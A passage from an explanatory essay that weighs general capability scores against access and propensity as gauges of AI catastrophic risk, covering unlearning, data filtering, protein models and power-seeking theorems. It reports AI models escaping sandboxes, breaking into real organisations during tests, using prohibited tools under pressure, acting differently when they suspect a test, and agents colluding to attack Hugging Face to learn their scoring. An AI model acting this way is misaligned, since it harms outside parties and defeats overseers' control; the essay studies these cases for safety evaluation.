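The forget loss falls as the model's activations on hazardous text move in the novice direction. The retain loss stays low as long as the model's activations on ordinary Wikipedia text barely change. α is the weight on the retain loss during training.

Li and colleagues applied the method to biology and cybersecurity in two models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. They measured general capability with MMLU, an exam that covers 57 subjects from law to physics. The scores are percentages.

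| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, before | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, after | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B, before | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B, after | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

After unlearning, Yi-34B's general score was still ten points higher than the original Zephyr-7B's, but its hazardous biology score was less than half of Zephyr's. Ranking the two models by general score would therefore have put the one with less hazardous knowledge first.

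The small losses on MMLU are less impressive than they look, because the exam covers 57 subjects. Zephyr's virology score fell from 52% to 23%, which is no better than guessing, but a fall of that size lowers a simple average across all subjects by only about half a point. The overall score is therefore a poor detector of hazardous knowledge, but it could also barely change despite a good deal of collateral damage. Yi-34B's computer security score, for example, fell from 84% to 46%, although much of that subject is about defending systems.

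How much a removal damages other abilities depends on which ones are close to the subject removed. In a side experiment, the researchers removed ordinary school and university subjects from Zephyr. Removing physics hardly affected mathematics, but removing law cut the jurisprudence score from 71% to 32% and the score on the whole exam by almost eight points. The damage also depends on the method. An older unlearning technique lowered Zephyr's score for hazardous biology by only six points and its MMLU score by thirteen, so a failed removal wouldn't prove that two abilities are inseparable.

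Unlearning resisted clever prompts well in a very small trial, which used one biology question and one cybersecurity question. An automated attack got the original Yi-34B to answer within 50 rounds of adjustment, while the unlearned version produced only gibberish after 2,500. However, after another model unlearned cybersecurity, training it on cybersecurity text restored its score. This is a serious weakness if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone can then retrain it.

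### Keeping the knowledge out from the start

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning about hazardous biology in the first place. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Some models learned from the full collection of text, and others from a collection without documents on that subject.

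To find those documents, the researchers had another AI model extract 6,178 technical terms from relevant scientific papers. Their strict filter removed every document that contained two or more of the terms, about 8% of the main collection. A milder version used a small classifier to check suspicious documents from the final phase of training and kept the harmless ones. The filtering added less than 1% to the total computation.

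They also noticed that WMDP is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. They therefore used two harder versions. One left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the other, the model rated each answer without seeing the other options.

The unfiltered model scored 43% and 36% on two versions of the hazardous biology test, the second of which hid the answer options. The strictly filtered model scored 35% and 24%, the second score being no better than chance. It averaged 55.5% on four general tests, compared with 56.1% for the unfiltered model. The mildly filtered model scored 34% and 27% on hazardous biology, and its general average rose to 57.9%, almost entirely because of one test of predicting the last word of a passage.

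Given the finding about long answers, a model that knew no biology but had good exam technique could score well above Zephyr's 29%. Unlearning may therefore have disrupted how Zephyr handled biology questions as well as removing facts. That would fit with the gibberish Yi-34B produced.

Filtering was much harder to undo than safeguards added after training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of hazardous-biology text, more than ten times as much as models with those safeguards. Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid the safeguards but didn't bring back the filtered knowledge. The protection is still modest, because retraining on that much hazardous text would now cost less than $100 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues expect an attacker to have more trouble collecting good training material. WMDP itself cost more than $200,000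 to develop.

The filter did not stop a model from using a document in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. They had lost the facts but could still read, and according to the substitution argument, a developer can't remove that general ability without ruining the product. Adding "circuit-breaking", a kind of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, blocked this route, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied documents together. An attacker who already has the right document could read it without the model's help, so the model may not add much.

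O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works for facts because facts are precise and come from a small share of the training text. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. A model doesn't need precise knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request.

This explanation fits weapons knowledge better than the other eight capabilities on the list. Li and colleagues likewise thought that some biological knowledge is mainly useful for attack, and that most cybersecurity knowledge also helps defenders. Deception would be far harder to filter out, because a developer would have to discard most novels and much of the news. None of these experiments tried to remove deception, persuasion or long-horizon planning, the abilities most closely connected with convergent subgoals.

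Several later projects have made the separation cleaner. *Deep Ignorance* discarded whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead, because unwanted text often appears inside otherwise harmless documents and discarding them all wastes good material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) assigns a hazardous subject to its own set of parameters during training. In a model trained on Wikipedia, this removed more biology knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of general knowledge. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training that pushed a model away from the unwanted subject, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute. Retraining the resulting one-billion-parameter model to match an unfiltered one would take over 20 times as much medical text as it would after filtering alone.

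These methods show that developers can keep some knowledge separate from the rest, but not that it is separate in a model whose developer made no such effort. A developer who wants one number to cover every model would have to know which ones had received this treatment. The models were also small, and the filtered ones in *Deep Ignorance* weren't competitive even with other models of their size, so it's unclear how much of the missing knowledge a model that reasons far better could work out for itself.

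### Narrow tools in biology

Some systems have hazardous abilities but little general ability to measure. A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a chatbot learns from sentences. It can predict how a change to a protein will affect its function, but it can't read or answer the questions on a law exam.

Such models are useful in medicine and biotechnology, and their developers usually publish the weights. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, warn that someone could also use them to design dangerous pathogens. More than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data that goes into AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). The developers of the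 biological models Evo 2 and ESM3-open left data about many viruses out of training.

These tools may be real examples of the dangerous low-scoring systems in the invented world C. They need a skilled user, so none of them would cause a catastrophe by itself, but they could help someone cause one.

Maiwald and colleagues used protein models to study what happens to a skill when its training data is filtered out and the model's other skills improve. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all available proteins and some without proteins from viruses. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect and were scored by a correlation, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

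| Training data | Gain on viral proteins, smallest to largest model | Gain on other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| All proteins | +0.196 | +0.232 |
| No viral proteins | +0.071 | +0.231 |

The filtered models improved as much as the others on ordinary proteins, but made only about 36% of the others' gain on viral proteins. The true share could be anywhere from 13% to 60%. General improvement helped with viral proteins, but most of the gain there came from training on them. If the same were true of chatbots, a filtered model's general score would increasingly overstate its hazardous knowledge as the model grew. Protein models don't reason their way to an answer, though, so the comparison may not hold.

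The safeguard was also weak against retraining. Maiwald and colleagues restored almost all of the lost performance by training the models on the missing proteins. Larger models took more work, but even the largest needed only about $80 of computing time. Any estimate of the catastrophic potential of a filtered tool with public weights therefore has to consider what the tool could do after cheap retraining.

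### General models and specialist work

Defenders of a general measure can reply that narrow tools are temporary, because general models are learning to do the same work. For example, OpenAI once trained a separate model, GPT-4b micro, for protein design, which it describes in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*. On 24 November 2026 it announced that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins using only reasoning and code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that laboratory tests found evidence that the designs worked on all five targets.

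The task was to design small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many medicines do. A partner company, Onava, made and tested 322 designs, of which 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). One target accounted for 18 of the 35 successes and another for only one, according to the Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

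GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes, and specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to test. The 10.9% success rate therefore reflects the general and specialised models working together. 凤凰网 notes that RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, had a success rate of 19% in its original paper, although that was a different experiment, so the comparison is only rough.

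The general models did better in some other tests. In a second experiment, GPT-6 redesigned the parts of small antibodies that grip the target, and 128 of the 182 versions attached to it. On a computer benchmark for building a protein around a required feature, OpenAI's strongest internal model succeeded 43.7% of the time and RFdiffusion 27.8%. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. oaoage also lists limits that OpenAI acknowledged. The models are weak at predicting a whole structure from its sequence, and they may have seen parts of some benchmarks in training. Attaching to a target is also only an early stage in developing a medicine.

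So general models can now do part of this specialised work, and the strongest one beats a leading specialised program on at least one benchmark. If the same thing happens in hazardous fields, a very high general score will be a reason to suspect that a model has dangerous skills nobody has tested yet. This process seems to be further along in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a general model that set records in mathematics and science and also reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities.

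The trend gives much less support to the idea that a low score rules out danger. Anyone who has downloaded a narrow tool can keep using it after a general model learns to do the same job. Companies also still find it worthwhile to build specialised models. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* presents a life-sciences model that combines the coding and tool use of the general model GPT-5.5 with greater skill in areas such as medicinal chemistry. OpenAI offers it only to organisations it has approved.

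General models can also put narrow tools within reach of more people. SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that it beat every previously tested model on three of SecureBio's four tests of biological knowledge (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio, 2026). The model was also very good at running protein-design workflows and reproducing published biological AI tools. With a chatbot's help, someone who wanted to cause harm could use a narrow tool that once needed an expert to operate it. An evaluator who measured the general model's exam results and the narrow tool's predictions separately would miss what they can do together.

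## The case that access and propensity matter as much as skill

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable blocks high-risk requests, such as writing a program to exploit a software flaw, and an older model answers them instead. The two would get the same score on an exam that triggered no blocks, but a criminal could do much more with Mythos.

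People who emphasise access and propensity think that harm requires the ability to cause it, the means to act, and an inclination to do harm in the system or its user. In their view, no amount of any two makes up for lacking the third. A capability test measures only the ability, whether it covers general capability or just Shevlane and colleagues' nine skills.

An estimate of a model's catastrophic potential assumes the model has a bad aim, so it can leave out propensity but must account for access. Someone deciding whether to release the model also needs to know how likely the harm is, which depends on propensity as much as ability.

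### Carlsmith's three conditions

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the kind of AI system that might take power from humanity. It would meet three conditions:

- **Advanced capability.** It outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion.
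- **Agentic planning.** It makes plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of how the world works, and carries them out.
- **Strategic awareness.** Its model of the world is reasonably accurate about what it would gain from having power over people and its surroundings.

The first condition doesn't require general capability. A system only has to excel at *some* powerful tasks, so Sotala's imaginary AI, which is mediocre at everything except taking over the world, could meet it.

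A defender of general measures can reply that planning and understanding power are abilities too, and that a good test of broad competence would include them. That is reasonable for the skill of planning, but the second condition also concerns how people use the system. A company can take a model that plans brilliantly and use it only to translate documents.

A catastrophe requires more than these three conditions. In Carlsmith's argument, some of these systems must also have bad aims and seek power, and their power-seeking must grow until it permanently disempowers humanity. Carlsmith gives each of six claims a rough probability, assuming that the earlier ones are true, so the probability that all six are true is the product. If each claim had an 80% chance, the product would be about 26%. Better safety training or tighter access could therefore lower the risk without making any system less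 capable.

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects to the usual picture of advanced AI as a single mind pursuing goals. He focuses on what AI systems do, which is mostly to provide services by performing tasks. The Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time, limits that an agent with an open-ended goal does not have.

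Drexler thinks that a wide enough range of services would amount to general intelligence. He calls his proposal "comprehensive AI services", and in a 2018 talk at EA Global he explained that "comprehensive" plays the same role as "general" in "artificial general intelligence". The proposal includes agents, but only as one kind of useful product.

The imaginary software company could replace its maintenance model with separate services that find flaws, draft repairs and test them, while an engineer decides what to do next. Together, the services might score as well as the original model on every capability test. But none would pursue a goal after finishing its task, so none would have a reason to resist shutdown or collect passwords.

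If this approach works, a collection of services could have a very high general score and pose little risk of escaping human control. The approach would protect much less against misuse, because a criminal could take the engineer's place and supply the goal and the persistence.

One reply is that competition would turn the services into agents. The engineer is slow and expensive, so a company that let another program choose which service to run, check the result and try again would get its repairs sooner, and its rivals would copy it. Each human approval that is removed makes the system more like a single agent with a goal. tailcalled's observation that an AI able to earn money on its own would be especially valuable supports this reply. Drexler can answer that these agents would still be products with limited jobs, but then their safety depends on how well somebody enforces the limits.

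### Budgets, setups and human hands

Even a measurement of pure skill depends on what the tester provides. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test on a simulated company network built by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all of them in three of ten attempts. The average number of completed steps kept rising as the model used more tokens, up to the limit of 100 million, and AISI expects that it would have got further with more.

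The result is therefore a minimum, and an attacker who can afford more computing power might do better. But the simulated network was an easier target than many real ones, because it had no human defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but AISI couldn't say how the model would do against well-defended ones.

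The software that connects a model to a test can matter just as much. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

Someone who favours general scores could accept all this and ask testers to use the largest budget and best setup available. That would be an improvement, but the score would then describe the model together with its budget and setup. If somebody invented a better setup a month after release, the model's catastrophic potential would rise even though the model hadn't changed.

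For many biological threats, the main thing missing is practical laboratory skill. Leading AI models were already outscoring experts on written biology tests in 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helped beginners in a real laboratory. The study recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading AI models without the usual safety filters. The others had only the internet.

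Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for another task they often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is better evidence that high exam scores don't translate directly into laboratory success than that AI doesn't help beginners.

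That evidence about AI is also old. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a newer exercise in which Anthropic gave people 16 hours to work on a biological scenario with Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the resulting reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. One of the top-rated teams consisted of experts on viruses that infect bacteria. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the participants did not produce any organisms. It is still unclear how much more a beginner could now do in the lab.

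### An internet connection nobody intended

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which internet access let Claude models break into outside organisations' real systems during tests. The tests asked the models to break into a simulated target and retrieve a secret. The models were told that they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests and the connection was open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 got into a security company's database.

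Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the same models, with the same skills, had been tested offline as intended.

The exercises resembled Drexler's services. Each called for one well-defined result, each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic found no sign that any model had a goal beyond the exercise. Yet the narrow task didn't limit the means the models used. This suggests that much of a service's safety has to come from restrictions on what it can access.

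Access explains only part of what happened. An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, also got into outside systems but stopped once it had identified them as real. Mythos 5 kept going despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic later replayed parts of the episode with increasingly clear clues, and Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

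The contrast between the two models may be partly due to luck, because the research model continued its attack in most replays. Later models are a better comparison. In a simulation of such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate case, in which AISI had deliberately turned on internet access. Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. It had the same skills and internet access in the other 34 runs, so together they made this behaviour possible but not inevitable.

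### Testing inclination separately

These incidents mix ability, access and inclination. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate inclination by giving models simulated tools that supplied the ability and access needed for dangerous actions. Even a model without hacking skills could then choose to hack. The benchmark's 5,874 tasks cover biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and self-proliferation.

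Each task gave the model two tools that were supposed to produce the same result. One was safe, while the instructions prohibited the other and described the damage it would do. The safe tool always returned an error that the model couldn't fix. The researchers then sent up to 12 increasingly urgent messages. Depending on the version of the task, these might shorten the deadline, threaten to replace the model, offer it more influence or suggest that nobody was watching. A model failed if it used the prohibited tool even once.

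The table gives failure rates for five of the twelve models. In the last column, the prohibited tool had a harmless-sounding name, but the warnings about it were just as explicit.

| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
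| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash look equally safe without pressure but are about 66 points apart under full pressure. The models also correctly identified the prohibited tool as off limits in more than 99% of cases.

Sehwag and colleagues compared the models' failure rates with their ratings on LMArena, a common measure of general language ability, to see whether general ability predicts these choices. The correlation was only about 0.10, which would account for roughly 1% of the variation between models. The paper is inconsistent about whether the more capable models were slightly safer or slightly less safe. With only twelve models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. Still, o3 had the lowest failure rate under pressure and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest,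 though both were among the strongest models of their time.

The rates were high partly because the design left models no honest way to finish the task, whereas a real employee with a broken tool can usually report the problem and wait. The rate was only 5.1% in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' experiment, where some jobs could be finished honestly. That experiment counted a different behaviour and tested different models, but Voudouris and colleagues would expect such a gap when the incentives differ.

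### More skill and fewer escapes

Anthropic's recent models show that propensity can improve while skill increases. The company tested them in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a program. Pogorelec reports that Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports the improvement.

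Mythos 5.2 is better at finding software flaws than the models before it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in Mozilla's scans.

Suppose a model has some chance of doing serious damage each time it leaves the sandbox, and that Mythos 5.2's greater skill doubles that chance. Mythos 5.2 would still do serious damage only about a sixth as often as Mythos 5. An evaluator who looked only at skill would have concluded that the newer model was more dangerous in every respect.

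However, the newer model may have behaved well partly because it suspected a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses audits in which Anthropic examined what was happening inside its models. Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test, and to let this affect a real choice, in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimated how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. These audits were separate from the sandbox test, so they can't show how much of the fall from 39% to 3.1% was a real improvement.

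This gives defenders of a general measure a reasonable point. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists a system's awareness of whether it is in training or in use as a precondition for the kind of catastrophe Carlsmith describes. cheema thinks that growing general ability has already made models better at recognising tests. If so, good behaviour in a test is hardest to trust in the most capable models, and a cautious evaluator would give less weight to a low measured propensity as general ability rises.

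Even a real improvement in propensity would not reduce the catastrophic harm that Mythos 5.2's skill and access make possible, because someone could steal the model and retrain it to behave differently. But the improvement would still matter for everyone who uses the model as Anthropic released it.

### Can an able system get its own access?

Defenders of measuring general capability can answer that access is itself a convergent subgoal. If a capable system can widen its own access, its initial permissions are a poor guide to what it could reach later, and measuring its capability also partly measures the access it could gain. In a small example, Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox to read files elsewhere. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

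METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a far larger one in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on a cybersecurity test, intending to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scoring them.

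Nobody had put these agents in contact with one another or given them permission to attack another company. They found collaborators, divided up the work, and reached milestones that METR says none of them could have reached alone. Some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the group. The agents' final goal was only a passing score, yet they still sought help, information and access, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts.

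But the agents already shared a store of software packages, which let them notice each other's activity, and OpenAI was running a huge number of them at once. A single copy would have had no others to recruit. The incident shows that capable agents can turn a little access into much more, and that the number of copies a company runs is an important affordance.

Propensity also contributed. The agents that first looked for a way to cheat had usually received, by accident, a task that was impossible to complete honestly, much like the models in PropensityBench. OpenAI called one of the models involved a "highly-persistent internal model". An equally skilled model that gave up sooner might never have found the others.

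METR's report supports the claim that able systems can widen their own access, but it doesn't establish how closely their success at this tracks general ability. Testing that would require comparing how far weaker and stronger models got in the same situation. METR was investigating a single incident, spent six days at OpenAI, and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

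An evaluator could run a small version of the missing experiment on the imaginary maintenance model by building a sealed copy of the company's network, giving the model its usual passwords and a harmful goal, and recording what else it reached. Repeating the test with weaker models, and with hundreds of copies of the model at once, would show how much of the extra access came from ability and how much from the company's choices.

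## What the power-seeking theorems prove

The argument for relying on general capability begins with the claim that the same few subgoals serve almost any final goal. Omohundro and Bostrom supported this with examples, such as a chess robot that has a reason to avoid being unplugged. But examples can't show how common such reasons are among all the goals an agent might have. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) worked out a way to count the goals that give an agent such reasons.

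### Power as an average over goals

In the theorems' model, the world has a finite number of *states*, and an agent moves between them by taking actions. A *reward function* represents the agent's final goal by giving each state a number, which the agent receives whenever it is in that state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

The agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1. It multiplies a reward one step away by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. A patient agent has a γ close to 1. An *optimal* policy earns the highest possible total of discounted rewards.

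Let V(s) be that highest total for an agent that starts in state s, and let R(s) be the reward for s itself. The power of the state is then

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over possible reward functions, of [V(s) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect what it gets there. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient. If the agent can move straight to any of several states and stay there forever, the discounting cancels out, and the power of its position is the average of the best reward it can reach.

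A state therefore has high power if an agent that started there could do well at many different goals. This is close to what people mean when they say money is power. Someone with a full bank account can pursue many more plans than someone in a prison cell.

### A fork with four ends

Suppose an agent comes to a fork. Going left leads to state A, and going right lets it choose between B, C and D. It stays wherever it ends up, and it is so patient that only the final state matters. Nobody knows its goal, so each end state gets a random reward, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. All four are equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is best for three quarters of goals.

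To compare the power of the two branches, suppose each end state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that goes left gets 0.5 on average. An agent that goes right gets the best of three rewards, which averages 0.75. In general, the best of *n* rewards averages *n*/(*n* + 1), so nine end states would give 0.9 and 99 would give 0.99.

The theorem doesn't need random rewards. Going left is best when the rewards are 10 for A, 6 for B, 3 for C and 1 for D. If A and B swap rewards, going right becomes best. Every goal for which left is best has a partner like this for which right is best, and no two goals have the same partner. So left can't be best in more than half of the arrangements of a given set of rewards. In this example, right is best in 18 of the 24 arrangements.

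Turner and colleagues prove that the same reasoning works whenever the larger branch contains a copy of the smaller one. It contains a copy if, once the states are suitably relabelled, the agent could do everything on the larger branch that it could do on the smaller one.

Being switched off is like the left branch because it is a single state that the agent can never leave. In Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost ends up at one "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of situations. Turner and colleagues show that an agent maximising its long-run average reward would stay alive under most reward functions, even though most of these look nothing like the game's scoring.

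"Most" is weaker than "almost any", however. The theorem guarantees only that the larger branch is best for at least as many goals as the smaller one. In the fork, the larger branch is best for 75% of goals. To reach 99%, there would have to be 99 end states on the right and one on the left. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner 2022), a doctoral dissertation, proves that the share of goals that favour gaining power increases with the amount of power at stake. The claim about "almost any" goal is therefore most plausible for very lopsided choices, like the one between shutdown and continued operation.

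Moving to the more powerful position is also not always worthwhile. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one path leads to a position with three possible end states, and another leads more directly to two of the same three. The first position has more power (3/4 versus 2/3), but the second path is best for two thirds of goals because it reaches their preferred end state sooner. Similarly, a student who is sure to become either a doctor or a nurse gains little from spending a year keeping a career in law open.

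### Agents that aren't perfect

The original theorem covers only optimal policies in environments the agent can observe completely. Real AI systems are rarely optimal at complicated tasks, and they usually observe only part of their surroundings. Turner and colleagues acknowledged both limits and wrote that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They also hadn't worked out when an agent that gains power takes it from others.

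A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drops the assumption that decisions are made perfectly. It covers many ways of making decisions, including ones that involve learning from experience and some randomness. The result depends on the decision-maker being "retargetable", which means, roughly, that someone could point it at a different outcome by changing a setting such as the goal. Most useful training methods are retargetable, because developers want to train the same kind of system for different jobs.

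This makes the theorems more relevant to real systems. But they still describe what happens across all the settings a system could have had, and a developer doesn't choose among those settings at random.

### Tarsney's grades of convergence

The philosopher Christian Tarsney thinks that theorems of this kind also assume too much about the agent's goals and surroundings. In Turner's first model, for example, every goal must be a sum of rewards collected over time. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) uses a more general model, in which an agent makes a series of choices, chance events occur at some points, and the process ends in one of several outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a *lottery*, a list of the outcomes with their probabilities. An agent has more power in a situation that offers a wider range of lotteries.

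Tarsney then imagines an agent whose goal is unknown. No outcome is more likely than another to be the one it wants, no goal is ruled out, and it isn't indifferent to everything. Offered a choice between two situations, how likely is this agent to pick the more powerful one? He distinguishes three grades of instrumental convergence:

- **Weak.** The agent is at least as likely to pick the more powerful situation as the other.
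- **Strict.** It is more likely to pick the more powerful situation.
- **Absolute.** It picks the more powerful situation with probability 1.

The grade depends on what "a wider range" means.

| What makes one situation more powerful | Grade of convergence |
|---|---|
| It offers every lottery the other does, and more | Strict |
| It extends the other's range in every direction | Absolute |
| It offers more, but only after relabelling the outcomes | Weak |
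| It extends the range in every direction, but only after relabelling | Strict |

Survival usually meets the first standard. An agent that survives can still do nothing, which has roughly the same result as being destroyed, and it can also do other things. Free information meets the standard too, at least in that it never reduces the range, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Extra money comes close to extending the range in every direction, because it improves the chances of success at almost anything. Tarsney admits that these claims involve some idealisation.

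Critics could say these results are true by definition. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, points out that if "power" just means the ability to get what you want at no cost, of course it is useful. Tarsney replies that the results also imply that any agent with a goal would accept at least a small chance of a bad outcome to reach a situation that extends what it can achieve in every direction.

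### Why power can't always be ranked

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of *all* situations by power could reliably predict an agent's choices without further information about its goals.

We can work through his proof with four possible outcomes. Suppose the agent must choose between a veto and a boost. The veto lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The boost lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

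| Agent's goal | Chance of success with the veto | Chance of success with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid one particular outcome | 1 | 5/6 |
| Get one particular outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please should take the veto and one that is hard to please should take the boost, so neither option is more powerful in general. An evaluator ranking AI systems on a single scale of "ability to gain power" would have the same difficulty, because the order could depend on which goals the evaluator had in mind.

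Gallow reaches a similarly mixed verdict with a different argument. He argues that an agent with an unknown goal is somewhat biased towards plans that give it more choices later, because there are more such plans, but also somewhat biased against them, because they leave more to chance. He doesn't know which bias would be stronger in a particular decision.

The problem becomes much smaller if an agent can get nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent that wants to avoid one outcome and an agent that wants to achieve one would both prefer this power to a veto or a boost. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts much more about an AI that has a good chance of overpowering everyone else. Even that AI might not try if it already expected to get most of what it wanted, or if trying required large sacrifices. The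 thesis may predict rather little in a world where many agents hold each other in check, as people and states do now.

This gives some support to the view that danger rises sharply at high levels of competence. A weak agent mostly faces choices like the one between the veto and the boost, while a very strong one might have the option of near-absolute power. But Tarsney's model doesn't specify how strong an agent must be to have that option, which depends on the rest of the world as well as on the agent.

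### Thorstad's objections

Tarsney wrote partly in response to Thorstad, whose earlier working paper was *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Thorstad's 2026 paper uses the name "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" for the claim that many intelligent agents would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Arguments about AI catastrophe depend on this strong claim.

The usual informal defence is that developers will build AI systems with faulty goals, and that such systems would seize power. Thorstad replies that a goal can be faulty without being nearly that bad. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have a faulty goal, but to be willing to disempower humanity, it would also have to care far too little about what happens to people.

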